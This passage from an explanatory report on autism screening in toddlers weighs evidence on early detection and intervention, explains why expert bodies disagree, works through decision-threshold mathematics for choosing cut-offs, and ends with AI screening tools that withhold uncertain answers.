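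If one false alarm in twenty left parents with lasting worry, raising the threshold would prevent about 58 such cases but miss 60 more children. The one in twenty is a guess, lasting worry and a missed case are not equal harms, and some of the 60 families would seek help despite the all-clear. Still, the higher threshold would not simply be kinder, because it would shift some of the harm from families of unaffected children to families of affected children.

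Raising the threshold would also make a pass less informative. About 1 in 260 children who pass at the lower threshold have the condition, compared with about 1 in 100 at the higher one. Parents would see the same word on the letter either way unless the clinic changed it.

Clinics can reduce false reassurance without moving the threshold by not calling a negative result a "pass". A letter could say that the questionnaire found few signs of autism at this age, that it misses some autistic children, and that parents should call if they notice particular changes. Using the Philadelphia figures, it could add that about 1 in 69 children with this result is autistic. But the parents of the other 68 would get the same letter, and some would start to worry.

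## What does a child lose by being missed or flagged late?

When a screen misses an autistic toddler, she probably loses some months of help, but nobody has shown how much those months matter. A threshold has to account for the benefit of correct flags as well as the harm of false alarms, because a clinic that considered only false alarms would never flag anyone. The benefit depends on whether a flag gets the child assessed sooner than she otherwise would be, whether her family then gets help, and whether the help works better if it starts earlier. Researchers have tested these steps separately, mostly in different children at different ages.

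### Does screening find children sooner?

The best evidence that standardised screening leads to more and earlier referrals comes from an American trial. *The Impact of Using Standardized Autism Screening on Referral to Specialist Evaluation* (Vivanti, 2024) reports that paediatric practices were randomly assigned either to continue as usual or to use the M-CHAT-R/F exactly as designed, with training and supervision. The screening practices referred 186 children, at an average age of 20.7 months, and the others referred 39, at 23.6 months. Drexel University's *Standardized Autism Screening During Pediatric Well Visits Identified More, Younger Children* reports 2,977 patients in the screening practices and 3,119 in the others, so the screening practices referred about five times as many children from a slightly smaller group.

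In both groups, most of the children who attended an assessment were autistic, so the extra referrals were not mainly false alarms, at least among the families who came. The autistic children from the screening practices had milder difficulties on average, which suggests that the checklist picked up children whom a doctor relying on judgement would have missed.

However, "usual care" often included some screening, done carelessly or overruled by the doctor, so the trial shows the value of screening properly rather than of screening at all. The principal investigator, Diana Robins, also created the checklist. The results cover only children whom the practices referred from toddler check-ups, so they leave out a child from a usual-care practice whom a nursery teacher noticed at the age of three.

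A trial in Iceland found little benefit from screening for autism. In *Evaluating screening for autism spectrum disorder using cluster randomization*, Jonsdottir, Saemundsen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned nine of the 17 health centres in the Reykjavik area to offer the M-CHAT-R/F, an autism checklist, at the 30-month check-up. The other eight did not offer it. The researchers used a national database to find every autism diagnosis over at least two years, including diagnoses of children the screening had missed. The rate was 2.13% among the 2,531 children invited to screening and 1.83% among the 2,183 who were not. Given the margin of error, screening could have led to anything from 23% fewer diagnoses to 75% more. Children in the invited group were referred about a month earlier, but both groups were diagnosed at about 55 months.

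Screening had a limited chance to help in Iceland. More than a third of the invited children never took part, including 23 of the 54 who turned out to be autistic. Children there also have general developmental checks at several ages, and almost all attend preschool from the age of two, so other adults have many chances to notice a problem. Screening at 30 months also can't bring detection forward by as much as screening at 18 months. The two trials are compatible if careful screening finds more children at a given visit, but many of them would have been noticed fairly soon anyway.

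*Primary Care Autism Screening and Later Autism Diagnosis* (2020), by Carbone and colleagues, reports a better-known figure from the Utah clinics. Autistic children who had screened positive were diagnosed at 38.5 months on average, compared with 48.5 months for those who had never been screened. This ten-month difference leaves out the autistic children who screened negative, about two thirds of all the autistic children screened. If they were diagnosed at the same age as the unscreened children, the average gain for all screened autistic children would be only about three months.

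Even those three months may not be due to screening, because children with obvious signs tend to be both flagged and diagnosed early. Nobody randomly assigned the Utah children to screening, and families who miss it may also have more trouble getting an assessment. AAFP reports that in Philadelphia, autistic children whom the checklist flagged got a diagnosis about seven and a half months before those it missed. That comparison is even weaker, because it includes no unscreened children.

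### Do flagged children reach help?

Many flagged toddlers don't get help, at least not straight away. *Adherence to screening and referral guidelines for autism spectrum disorder in toddlers* (Wallis, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) reports the Philadelphia referral figures. American guidelines at the time called for three referrals after a positive screen: to early intervention (a public programme for children under three with developmental delays), to a hearing specialist and for an autism evaluation. Only 3.7% of the 2,882 flagged toddlers got every referral they should have had. More were connected to early intervention, with 26% already in the programme and another 31% referred by doctors. Early intervention doesn't require an autism diagnosis, so a child can start speech therapy while waiting for an assessment.

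Among the 100 children who were still positive after the follow-up interview, doctors referred only 48% for an autism evaluation. Some of the doctors who didn't refer a child may have doubted the flag, but doubt can't explain every case. The study counted only referrals made at that visit, so some of the other children may have got one later.

A lower threshold helps less when doctors don't refer the children it flags. The Philadelphia checklist flagged about 39 of every 100 autistic toddlers. If doctors referred 48% of those, about 19 would go on to an evaluation. Referring all 39 would help about as many autistic children as doubling the checklist's sensitivity, without flagging any more families.

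A second American study, of 530 flagged children, found much the same. The Transmitter reports that 344 of them never got a specialist referral. According to Physician's Weekly, children whose doctors referred them at the time of the failed screen got a diagnosis 16 months earlier than those referred later. Doctors probably refer the clearest cases first, so the delay in referral can't account for all 16 months. Still, the gap is larger than any the studies found for screening itself.

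Doctors wait partly for practical reasons and partly out of habit. Morelli, Pati and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges to implementation of developmental screening in urban primary care*, held focus groups with 22 clinicians and 8 parents in Philadelphia before their practices introduced screening. The clinicians trusted their own judgement more than questionnaires or parents' reports, and one described telling parents they would see how the child was doing in a couple of months. The parents wanted doctors to act sooner. One mother had complained about her child's delay for a long time before anyone listened.

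Helping families after a positive screen makes some difference. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe a trial that offered low-income families a "navigator" to guide them through appointments and paperwork. In that group, 15 of 142 children completed an autism evaluation, compared with 5 of 133 in the comparison group. But the share who got an early intervention plan was almost the same, at 23% and 22%. Fewer than half of the families in the navigator group actually got a navigator.

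Families who do get a referral then have to wait for an assessment. In Iceland, about a year and a half passed between referral and diagnosis, with or without screening. In a British survey that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, only 17.9% of autism services said they always met the national guidance on assessment, and referrals had more than doubled in four years.

Where specialists are scarce, false alarms also make autistic children wait longer for an assessment. In the invented group of 10,000 toddlers, the lower threshold flagged 2,210 children and the higher one 986. If local specialists could assess 1,000 children a year, they would need more than two years to see everyone flagged at the lower threshold and just under one year at the higher. The higher threshold missed 60 more autistic children, but the 210 it found would get an answer much sooner.

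### Does starting earlier help?

One randomised trial has directly tested whether autistic toddlers do better when intervention starts earlier. *Earlier Intervention Is Better for Toddlers with ASD* (Guthrie, Wetherby and colleagues, 2016) presented the first results, and the full paper followed in 2023. The researchers taught the parents of 82 toddlers to encourage communication during everyday activities. Half the families began with individual coaching when the child was about 18 months old, two or three times a week for nine months. The other half began with a weekly group class. The two groups swapped when the children were about 27 months old.

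Children gained more from the individual coaching at 18 months than at 27 months. The difference appeared in their understanding and use of language, in social communication, pretend play and similar skills, and in daily living skills such as feeding themselves, but not in autism symptoms, movement or visual problem-solving. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that the timing effect did not extend to the group class, which suggests that the difference was not just a result of toddlers developing faster at 18 months whatever their parents do.

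In The Transmitter's *Autism intervention before age 2 may aid social, language skills*, Micheal Sandbank, a researcher who was not involved in the study, points out that the benefit for spoken language appeared in parents' reports but not on a test given to the child. The parents knew which coaching they were getting. Families who had the individual coaching first could also use what they had learned in the group class, which would make the two kinds of coaching harder to compare. Most of the families were white and well educated. The timing effect covers only progress during the nine months of coaching, so it doesn't show whether the early starters were still ahead at school.

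The children's ages are a bigger problem for the argument about screening. The trial compared starting at 18 months with starting at 27, while the Utah children were diagnosed at 38 or 48 months and the Icelandic children at 55. The trial can't show whether nine months matters less at four than at one and a half. Few families start early enough to benefit from what it did find. In an American survey that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, only 15% of autistic preschool children had received early intervention before the age of two.

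Other treatment trials had mixed results. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe a trial of the Early Start Denver Model, a play-based therapy, in which children who started between 18 and 30 months gained more in IQ and everyday skills than children in ordinary community care. But *Parent-Mediated Interventions for Infants under 24 Months at Risk for Autism* covers a trial in which a version delivered by parents did no better than community care. Younger toddlers in that trial progressed faster in both groups, though starting age was not randomly assigned.

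Children found by screening might also respond differently to treatment, because their difficulties tend to be milder than those of children whose parents sought help. They could have less to gain, or they could find it easier to learn. Grigore and colleagues found only four studies of early treatment in children identified by screening, and most reported no significant improvement. A further trial, Florida State University's *Effectiveness Trial of Mobile ESI for Toddlers With Autism*, was meant to test a version of the parent coaching in this group. It ended in April 2025 with 52 enrolled because it could not recruit enough families.

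### Is an earlier diagnosis good in itself?

A programme can lower the average age at diagnosis without helping anyone. If a boy is diagnosed at two instead of four, but therapy doesn't start until he is four and a half, screening has given him little except two more years as "an autistic child", which may change what adults expect of him. His parents may also give up a lot. Some therapy programmes take up to 40 hours a week, and Grigore and colleagues point out that most of the work falls to mothers, some of whom lose their careers over it.

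An early diagnosis is also less certain. In the five studies that Grigore and colleagues reviewed, between 72% and 100% of children diagnosed with autism at a young age still had the diagnosis at follow-up, usually about two years later. In one of the studies where every child kept the diagnosis, clinicians could postpone diagnosing difficult cases, and most of the children in those cases later turned out not to be autistic.

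Catherine Lord, who helped lead the coaching trial, told Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that the coaching was unlikely to cause harm and could help many children, "with or without autism". She wants services to admit children without waiting for a formal diagnosis. *Randomised trial of a parent‐mediated intervention for infants at high risk* shows that this is feasible. Parents of 28 babies with a family history of autism had 12 coaching sessions before their child could be diagnosed. Over the following two years, their babies showed somewhat fewer early signs of autism than 26 babies whose parents had no coaching, although the difference was not statistically significant at any single age.

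If help can start without a diagnosis, a flagged child can get useful support within weeks, and even a late talker flagged by mistake may benefit. But this weakens the case for screening for autism in particular, because a general developmental check could lead to the same help without raising the question of autism. The benefit also depends on having enough places. Where there are too few, a child who needs little help may take a place from one who needs a lot.

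### Why expert bodies disagree

The main expert bodies looked at similar gaps in the evidence but gave three different answers, largely because they disagree about what to do without proof.

In 2016 the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care strongly recommended against screening children aged one to four with standard questionnaires when neither parents nor clinicians have concerns. Its *Developmental Delay* reports no evidence that screening led to better health outcomes than surveillance alone. The task force expected many false positives, which could cause anxiety, mislabelling and unnecessary treatment. It had no measurements of those harms, but it put the burden of proof on supporters of screening. Its advice concerns tools for general developmental delay, so it doesn't directly cover the M-CHAT.

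The US Preventive Services Task Force also wanted proof of better outcomes and didn't find it. In its 2016 statement, *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children*, it accepted that screening tools can detect autism. But no study had followed the outcomes of children found by screening, and the treatment trials were mostly small and involved older children someone was already worried about. The task force therefore made no recommendation and left the decision to clinicians. Grigore and colleagues describe this as advice against screening, but the task force explicitly said it was not.

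The two task forces differ most clearly on harm. The American one thought the harms were "likely to be small", partly because behavioural therapy seemed to carry few risks. That is a reasonable guess about therapy, but the task force had no data on what a wrong flag does to a family. If it had assumed, as the Canadians did, that false alarms were a serious harm, the same lack of proven benefit would have pointed towards recommending against screening.

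The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends autism screening for every child at 18 and 24 months. Morelli and colleagues trace its advice on developmental screening to growing concern that doctors were overlooking delays, and they cite evidence that surveillance alone may find fewer than half of affected children. The academy acted because questionnaires find children whom doctors miss and early help seems to work, without waiting for a trial showing that screened children do better in the long run. It recommended universal screening before anyone had measured the harms to families, in effect treating a missed child as the more serious risk.

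A Spanish group, PrevInfad, took a middle position in 2017. *Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* reports that the group weakly recommended against using the M-CHAT for all children but strongly recommended it for those at high risk, such as the siblings of autistic children. All these bodies would probably agree about a toddler whose parents are worried. Both task forces' statements exclude such children, because looking into a parent's concern isn't screening.

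Among the newer trials, Vivanti's results support the academy's view that doctors overlook children whom a checklist would find, while the Icelandic results support the Canadian view that good surveillance leaves screening little to add. Kurmashev and Karaieva still gave the academy's advice as current in August 2026. The US task force's research plan for its update, USPSTF's *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2021), lists stigma, family distress and false reassurance among the harms to review. The task force still described the update as in progress in January 2026. In 2024 it again found the evidence on speech and language delay insufficient, and Contemporary Pediatrics (2024) reports that the task force asked for research on labelling and parents' anxiety.

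The trial that Vivanti reports may eventually supply some of the missing proof. *Connecting the Dots* (McClure, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was designed to combine screening with high-quality treatment and follow the children's long-term outcomes. So far, the trial has shown only that careful screening leads to more and earlier referrals.

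## How is a threshold calculated when being told does harm?

A clinic should flag a child when the expected benefit of telling the parents is greater than the expected harm. If a correct flag does twenty times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the clinic should flag any child whose chance of having the condition is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. This calculation is short, but the ratio of twenty is much harder to justify, because nobody has measured the good and the harm in the same units.

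To derive the rule, let B be the net benefit of telling the parents of a child who has the condition, and H the net harm of telling the parents of a child who doesn't. If the child's chance of having the condition is p, telling gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. Telling is better than saying nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

and rearranging this gives

p > H / (H + B)

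The right-hand side is the break-even chance, at which telling and staying silent are equally good. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so any unit works as long as both use it.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) credits the formula to Pauker and Kassirer, who published it in 1975 to help doctors decide whether to treat a patient who might not be ill. The same reasoning applies to any action, including raising a flag. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends it to referring a patient and to telling someone that they have an untreatable disease.

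B is only the gain over what would have happened without the flag, so it is small if a nursery teacher would have noticed the child a month later. B also depends on how well the help works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, a risk of 5% would be enough. Similarly, if only half of correctly flagged children got help sooner, B would fall from 20 to 10 and the break-even chance would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%. The low referral rates in Philadelphia make this a realistic worry.

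H is an average across wrongly flagged families, some of whom, such as those of late talkers, may gain from the flag. If wrongly flagged families gained on balance, H would be negative and the clinic should flag everyone. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* requires H to be above zero, on the grounds that every treatment does some harm. For a flag, a positive H is an assumption, though probably a safe one where families wait months for an assessment. H should also include the delay that a false alarm causes for other children in the queue, which a survey of flagged families would miss.

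### When parents hear silence as a pass

The basic formula treats silence as neutral, but many parents will take it as a pass. Let F be the cost of that false reassurance to a child who has the condition, and G the comfort it gives the family of a child who doesn't. For a child with the condition, a flag is now better than a pass by B + F. For a child without it, a flag is worse than a pass by H + G. The break-even chance becomes

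(H + G) / (H + G + B + F)

False reassurance is a reason to flag more children, but the comfort of true reassurance is a reason to flag fewer. With H at 1 and B at 20, the break-even chance is 4.8% before reassurance is counted. If the harm of false reassurance, F, is 5, the break-even chance falls to 4.2% when the comfort is worth 0.1 and rises to 5.7% when it is worth 0.5. A little comfort makes a large difference because it is compared with H, which is also small. In this example, treating silence as a pass lowers the break-even chance only if the harm of false reassurance is more than twenty times the benefit of true reassurance.

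None of the four quantities has a reliable value for autism screening:

| Quantity | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| H, harm of a false alarm | A survey of parents' feelings while they answered the questionnaires, and interviews after false alarms | Measurements taken when parents hear about a flag and while they wait |
| B, benefit of a correct flag | A trial of parent coaching that began at 18 or 27 months | The gain at the ages when most autistic children start getting help |
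| F, cost of false reassurance | Adults who waited longer for a diagnosis after a normal test | Any measurement in autism screening |
| G, comfort of a true pass | Less distress after normal results in ovarian cancer and diabetes screening | Any measurement in autism screening |

Anyone who does try to measure them should avoid counting the same thing twice. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that the harm of a false positive is normally measured against the good of a correct negative. If researchers ask parents how much worse a false alarm is than a pass, the answer already includes G.

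### Three cut-offs for the same 10,000 toddlers

The formula gives a probability, but a clinic has to choose a cut-off score. In the invented group of 10,000 toddlers, the original, low cut-off flags 90% of the 300 children with the condition and 20% of the others. A high cut-off flags 60% of those with the condition and 5% of the others. Moving from the low cut-off to the high one misses 90 more children with the condition and spares 1,455 families a false alarm, about 16 families for each extra child missed.

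The table shows a total score for each threshold, calculated as B for every correct flag minus H for every false alarm. The middle row is the stricter threshold from the discussion of false reassurance, which flags 70% of true cases and 8% of non-cases. For simplicity, staying silent again counts as neither a benefit nor a harm.

| Cut-off | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV | Total if B = 20, H = 1 | Total if B = 20, H = 2 |
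|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 270 | 1,940 | 12% | 3,460 | 1,520 |
| Middle | 210 | 776 | 21% | 3,424 | 2,648 |
| High | 180 | 485 | 27% | 3,115 | 2,630 |

The low cut-off is better when H, the average harm from a false alarm, is 1, but the high one is clearly better when H is 2. H could double without most families being any more upset. If one false alarm in twenty left parents with a lasting worry that added 20 units of harm, equal to the benefit of a correct flag, H would rise from 1 to 2. A survey that found only mild distress in 95% of families would therefore not show which cut-off is better.

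Much smaller changes can also alter the result. The low cut-off beats the high one only when B is more than about 16 times H, and beats the middle one only when B is more than about 19 times H. Raising H from 1 to 1.05 makes the middle cut-off the best of the three. Nobody knows H to within 5%, so we can't use the formula to choose between the low and middle cut-offs for this test.

### Why the average flagged child is the wrong one to look at

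A clinic that checks only its PPV could easily choose the wrong cut-off. A PPV above the break-even chance shows that using the cut-off is better than flagging nobody, but not that the cut-off is in the right place. Suppose H is 2, so the break-even chance is 9.1%. The low cut-off has a PPV of 12%, but the children with high scores raise that average. The children whom only the low cut-off flags have a chance of just 5.8% (90 out of 1,545), so flagging them does more harm than good on average.

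The 5.8% is also an average. The chance is 4.9% among children between the low and middle cut-offs, and 9.3% among those between the middle and high ones. The middle cut-off does best when H is 2 because the clinic should lower the cut-off only while the next children it would flag have a chance above 9.1%.

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science and medicine, give the same rule in an appendix on choosing a cut-off. Among children who score exactly at the best cut-off, the number with the condition multiplied by the burden of missing one equals the number without it multiplied by the burden of a false alarm. Children with much higher or lower scores are left out of the calculation because a small change in the cut-off doesn't affect them.

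For this reason, *Is a Positive Developmental-Behavioral Screening Score Sufficient to Justify Referral?* claims that PPV overstates the chance of a condition for many children who screen positive. In Sheldrick's example in Scientific American, the chance is 9% for a child who scores 3 and 58% for a child who scores 9. If scores were spread the same way for a condition as rare as autism, a child who scored exactly 6 would have about a 6% chance of having it, compared with a PPV of about 8%.

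Real questionnaires show the same problem. *Thresholds and accuracy in screening tools for early detection of psychopathology* compared two widely used behaviour questionnaires with psychiatric interviews in three sets of data. Both questionnaires were good at identifying groups of children at higher risk, but children who scored at or near the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity were unlikely to have a disorder. That cut-off may still be justified, because flagging an unlikely condition can be worthwhile if B is much larger than H. But this needs to be argued, and according to the 2017 review, people who recommend cut-offs seldom make the argument.

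The review recommends matching the step after a positive screen to the cut-off, so a clinic can sometimes choose a gentler next step instead of moving the cut-off. Suppose a follow-up phone call does a family a tenth as much harm as a false referral. In the study of 11,190 children at routine visits, the follow-up interview cleared about five in six of the children wrongly flagged and missed no known case. Starting with a call would then do the family of a wrongly flagged child, on average, about 0.27 times the harm of a false referral, and the break-even chance would fall from 4.8% to about 1.3%. So it can be worth asking parents a few more questions even when the score is too low to justify telling them that their son may be autistic.

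In a later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds for this kind of choice, one for further testing and a higher one for treating without it. The M-CHAT-R/F is similar, with an interview at 3 points and the option of immediate referral at 8. Clinics that skip the interview and refer at 3 points are using the lower threshold for referral, the more harmful action.

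A clinic can also tell parents the estimated chance of autism, rather than only that the result was positive. *Evidence‐based use of scalable biomarkers to increase diagnostic efficiency* recommends calculating how much a result in each band of scores should change that estimate. Parents of a child with a borderline score would then hear an estimate for children with similar scores.

### Net benefit and decision curves

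Net benefit is the total score from the table, expressed in correct flags. Researchers multiply the number of false alarms by H/B and subtract the result from the number of correct flags. If B is 20 times H, the low cut-off's net benefit is 270 − 1,940/20, or 173 per 10,000 children. This is as good as a screen that correctly flagged 173 children and raised no false alarms. The high cut-off's net benefit is about 156.

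Vickers and colleagues compare H/B to an exchange rate, since it converts false alarms into correct flags. People disagree about the rate, so a decision curve plots net benefit for a range of break-even chances. It also plots flagging everyone and flagging nobody, two strategies that need no test. A test is worth using only where its curve is above both.

For the 10,000 toddlers, the curves would show that the best strategy depends on the break-even chance as follows.

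| Break-even chance | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Flag everyone |
| 0.4% to 4.9% | Low cut-off |
| 4.9% to 9.3% | Middle cut-off |
| 9.3% to 27% | High cut-off |
| Above 27% | Flag nobody |

Someone who thinks the good done by a correct flag is only twice the harm done by a false alarm has a break-even chance of 33% and should not use this test at any of the three cut-offs. People who disagree about the exact values may still choose the same cut-off, because anyone with a break-even chance between 10% and 25% would choose the high one.

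Researchers still have to choose which range of thresholds the curve covers. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which tests AI screening for opioid misuse, uses 5% to 50%. For the toddlers, that range would rule out the low cut-off without discussion, because it leaves out everyone who would accept more than 19 false alarms for one correct flag.

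### Value judgements in ordinary methods

Developers often choose a cut-off without mentioning benefit or harm, but every cut-off implies some ratio between them. A common default for AI models is to flag anyone whose estimated chance is 50% or more. Dominitz and Manski call this a convention without a clear principle behind it. It is right only if B equals H, meaning that missing an autistic child is exactly as bad as a false alarm. Very few people would accept that, and a model using this default would not flag a toddler with a 40% chance of autism.

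Another common method is to choose the cut-off that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This gives both kinds of accuracy equal weight, but when a condition is rare, one percentage point of specificity affects many more families than one point of sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the method sets the break-even chance equal to the base rate. At a base rate of 3%, a missed child counts as much as about 32 false alarms. Among the younger siblings of autistic children, about 20% of whom are autistic, a missed child counts as much as only four. It is hard to see why a false alarm should matter eight times as much in the second group as in the first.

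Youden's index can't distinguish between missed cases and false alarms. *An Early Lexical Screening Tool for British English* uses it to choose a cut-off for toddlers' understanding of words, and reports a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 67%. These figures appear to be the wrong way round. The study's PPV of 40% and overall accuracy of 86% fit only if the test found six of the nine children at risk and wrongly flagged nine of the other 76. Swapping the figures leaves the index at 0.55, but changes whether the test misses a third of the children at risk or wrongly flags a third of the others.

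According to *A system dynamics model of clinical decision thresholds* (2016), which simulates how paediatricians decide on referrals, this method is typical of developmental and behavioural screens. The simulation assumes that 15% of children have a disorder, so the method implies a break-even chance of 15%. It also assumes that doctors regret a missed case three times as much as a wrong referral, which implies a break-even chance of 25%. A doctor with those values would be right not to refer a child who has a 20% chance of a disorder, even after a positive screen. This could explain some of the missing referrals in Philadelphia, though the "three times" is an assumption. Doctors may also underestimate how often they miss children. In the simulation's main scenario, they hear about only 27% of the cases they miss but 80% of their wrong referrals.

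Some researchers set a minimum sensitivity instead. *Improving screening methods for psychosis in an adolescent help-seeking population* chose the first cut-off that found at least 80% of cases, and accepted moderate specificity because a false positive does not lead to an invasive procedure. This reasoning leaves out how a 15-year-old might feel on hearing that she could be developing psychosis, although a low cut-off may well have been right, since the teenagers were already seeking help and the next step was an interview. *Preliminary Testing of the English Version of the Adolescent Screener*, a study of a test for intellectual disability, uses a conventional target of 70% for each measure of accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues object that such targets have no basis in decision theory. Requiring 90% sensitivity would select the low cut-off for the toddlers whether H was 1 or 100.

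Even when a guideline states its threshold as a probability, it may not explain the choice. American guidelines recommend preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is above 1.7%. This threshold implies that the benefit of treating a woman who would have developed cancer is about 58 times the harm of treating one who wouldn't. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of the figure in the documentation, and they think it odd that the threshold doesn't vary with a woman's age or other illnesses.

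Developers can show what the judgement involves without settling it. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports what would happen to every 1,000 heart patients at five thresholds, alongside the one chosen by Youden's index. If developers published similar tables for developmental screens, clinics could compare the screens in the same way.

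### When the model's probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if a child's estimated chance of having the condition is accurate. A model is calibrated if, among all the children it gives a 5% chance, about 5% have the condition. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. As Vickers and colleagues point out, dividing every estimate by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% chance of cancer would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

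Autism models trained on equal numbers of autistic and other children are likely to be badly calibrated in a clinic. Suppose such a model is accurate for its training group and gives a toddler a score of 0.5, which means the child's behaviour is equally typical of both groups. If 3% of the clinic's toddlers are autistic, this child's chance of being autistic is 3%, not 50%. A score of 0.9 means a chance of about 22%. A clinic with a break-even chance of 4.8% should flag children who score above about 0.62. If it used 0.048 as the cut-off, it would also flag some children whose real chance was less than 1 in 600.

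A model can separate the groups well but still be poorly calibrated, and a poorly calibrated model can do more harm than treating everyone alike. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women it distinguished malignant from benign tumours very well, with an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. If finding a cancer does nine times as much good as unnecessary major surgery does harm, the threshold should be 10%. Because the model's estimates were too low, a threshold of 6% gave the best results. Correcting the estimates with data from the place where doctors will use them is better than lowering the threshold.

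Some error remains after any correction. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) calculate which threshold limits the worst possible loss when a model's estimates may be wrong by a known amount. They find that when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the possible error is large enough, the threshold should be lower than the usual formula gives. One reason is that a probability can't be below zero. If a model estimates 4% and may be wrong by eight percentage points, the true probability is between 0% and 12%, so the estimate could be too low by eight points but too high by only four.

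### Choosing when the numbers are uncertain

Dominitz and Manski propose a rule, called minimax regret, for cases where a doctor knows only a range for the patient's chance. Regret is the loss from a choice compared with the best choice she could have made if she had known the true chance. For each option, she works out the largest regret it could cause, then picks the option where that is smallest. With two options, this means she should act if the middle of the range is above the break-even chance.

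For example, suppose a toddler's chance of autism is between 2% and 12%. The midpoint is 7%, so the clinic should flag him if the break-even chance is 4.8% but not if it is 9.1%. With B at 20 and H at 1, not flagging him loses at most 1.52 units (if his true chance is 12%), while flagging him loses at most 0.58 units (if it is 2%).

The rule depends heavily on the ends of the range and ignores which values are more likely. With no information, the range runs from 0% to 100% and its middle is 50%, so a clinic that thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm would flag every child. Clinics can do better because they know roughly how common autism is. The rule is more useful when a child is unlike those the developers tested the model on and researchers can defend a fairly narrow range.

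Dominitz and Manski say that their approach also works, with small changes, when the benefits and harms are uncertain. This is probably the more important use for alarm thresholds. Suppose the clinic knows that B is 20 but knows only that H is between 1 and 2. Using the totals in the table, the largest possible regret is 1,128 units for the low cut-off, 36 for the middle one and 345 for the high one. Even without knowing H exactly, the clinic should choose the middle cut-off, because it is never far from the best.

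### Can worry and a missed diagnosis share a scale?

Many people will object that a mother's sleepless nights and a child's delayed speech are too different to compare. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a radiotherapy study that itself uses net benefit, says that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. If so, "B = 20" is made up, and using it presents an opinion as a calculation.

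The objection is right about precision, but a clinic can't avoid comparing the two. If it chooses the low cut-off over the high one, it accepts about 16 more false alarms for each extra child it finds, even if nobody says so. Putting a number on the comparison at least lets other people dispute it. Doctors make such comparisons all the time. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat suspected malaria when it isn't very likely, but want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

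The comparison also needs only a ratio, and a rough one may be enough. Clinicians from several countries could not agree on a single threshold for major ovarian surgery, but they agreed that it should be between 5% and 40%. Using Van Calster and colleagues' model did better than operating on everyone or no one across that range, so the disagreement didn't affect whether the model was worth using.

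People may count only the harms that are easy to express in numbers. Rothblum and Yona quote a worked example for bowel cancer that gives a missed cancer a value of −100, a cancer found by screening −11 and a false positive −1, so B is 89 times H. The −1 covers the risk of bleeding or a perforated bowel, but not fear. An autism questionnaire carries no such physical risk, so the same method would give it an H of almost zero.

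A deeper objection is that the formula allows mild worry in enough parents to outweigh one child being found late. Some people will think no amount of mild worry could do that, but they can still use the formula if they count only serious harms. If one false alarm in twenty leaves lasting worry, as guessed earlier, the low cut-off would leave about 73 more families with lasting worry than the high one and would find 90 more children. Those numbers are close enough that the choice depends on how bad the lasting worry is and how much the 90 children gain, and researchers could study both.

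When reasonable people weigh the harms and benefits differently, a clinic doesn't have to use one threshold for every family. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a proposal for two treatment thresholds. Doctors recommend treatment above the upper threshold and advise against it below the lower one. Between them, the decision depends on the patient's preference. If H is between 1 and 2 and B is 20, the middle zone for the toddlers would run from 4.8% to 9.1%. The 1,224 children between the low and middle cut-offs have an average chance of 4.9%, which is just inside that zone.

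## Can an AI tool tell fewer families wrongly without missing more children?

An AI tool can spare families false alarms without missing many more children if it gathers more information before anyone tells the parents. Giving no result in uncertain cases also reduces false alarms, but it leaves many children without an answer, and whether they are missed depends on what the clinic does next. Showing results to a doctor first helps only if the doctor can recognise the tool's mistakes, and experiments suggest that doctors often can't.

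### Declining to answer

Most screening tools have one threshold, so every child gets a positive or negative result. A tool that can abstain has two thresholds. Scores above the upper one give a positive result, scores below the lower one give a negative result, and scores in between give neither.

In *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025) tested letting a model withhold uncertain answers. The model estimates the chance of autism from people's ratings of short videos, and they deliberately used videos of mixed quality, showing 1,031 children. With a single threshold of 0.5, the model was right for 68.6% of the children. When it gave no answer between thresholds of about 0.30 and 0.75, it left up to 30% of the children unanswered and was right for 76.3% of the rest. These figures imply that a yes or no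 would have been right for only about half of the unanswered children.

The answers the tool withheld were therefore of very little use. But the share of all children who got a right answer fell from 69% to about 53%. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same children, so the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller with other children.

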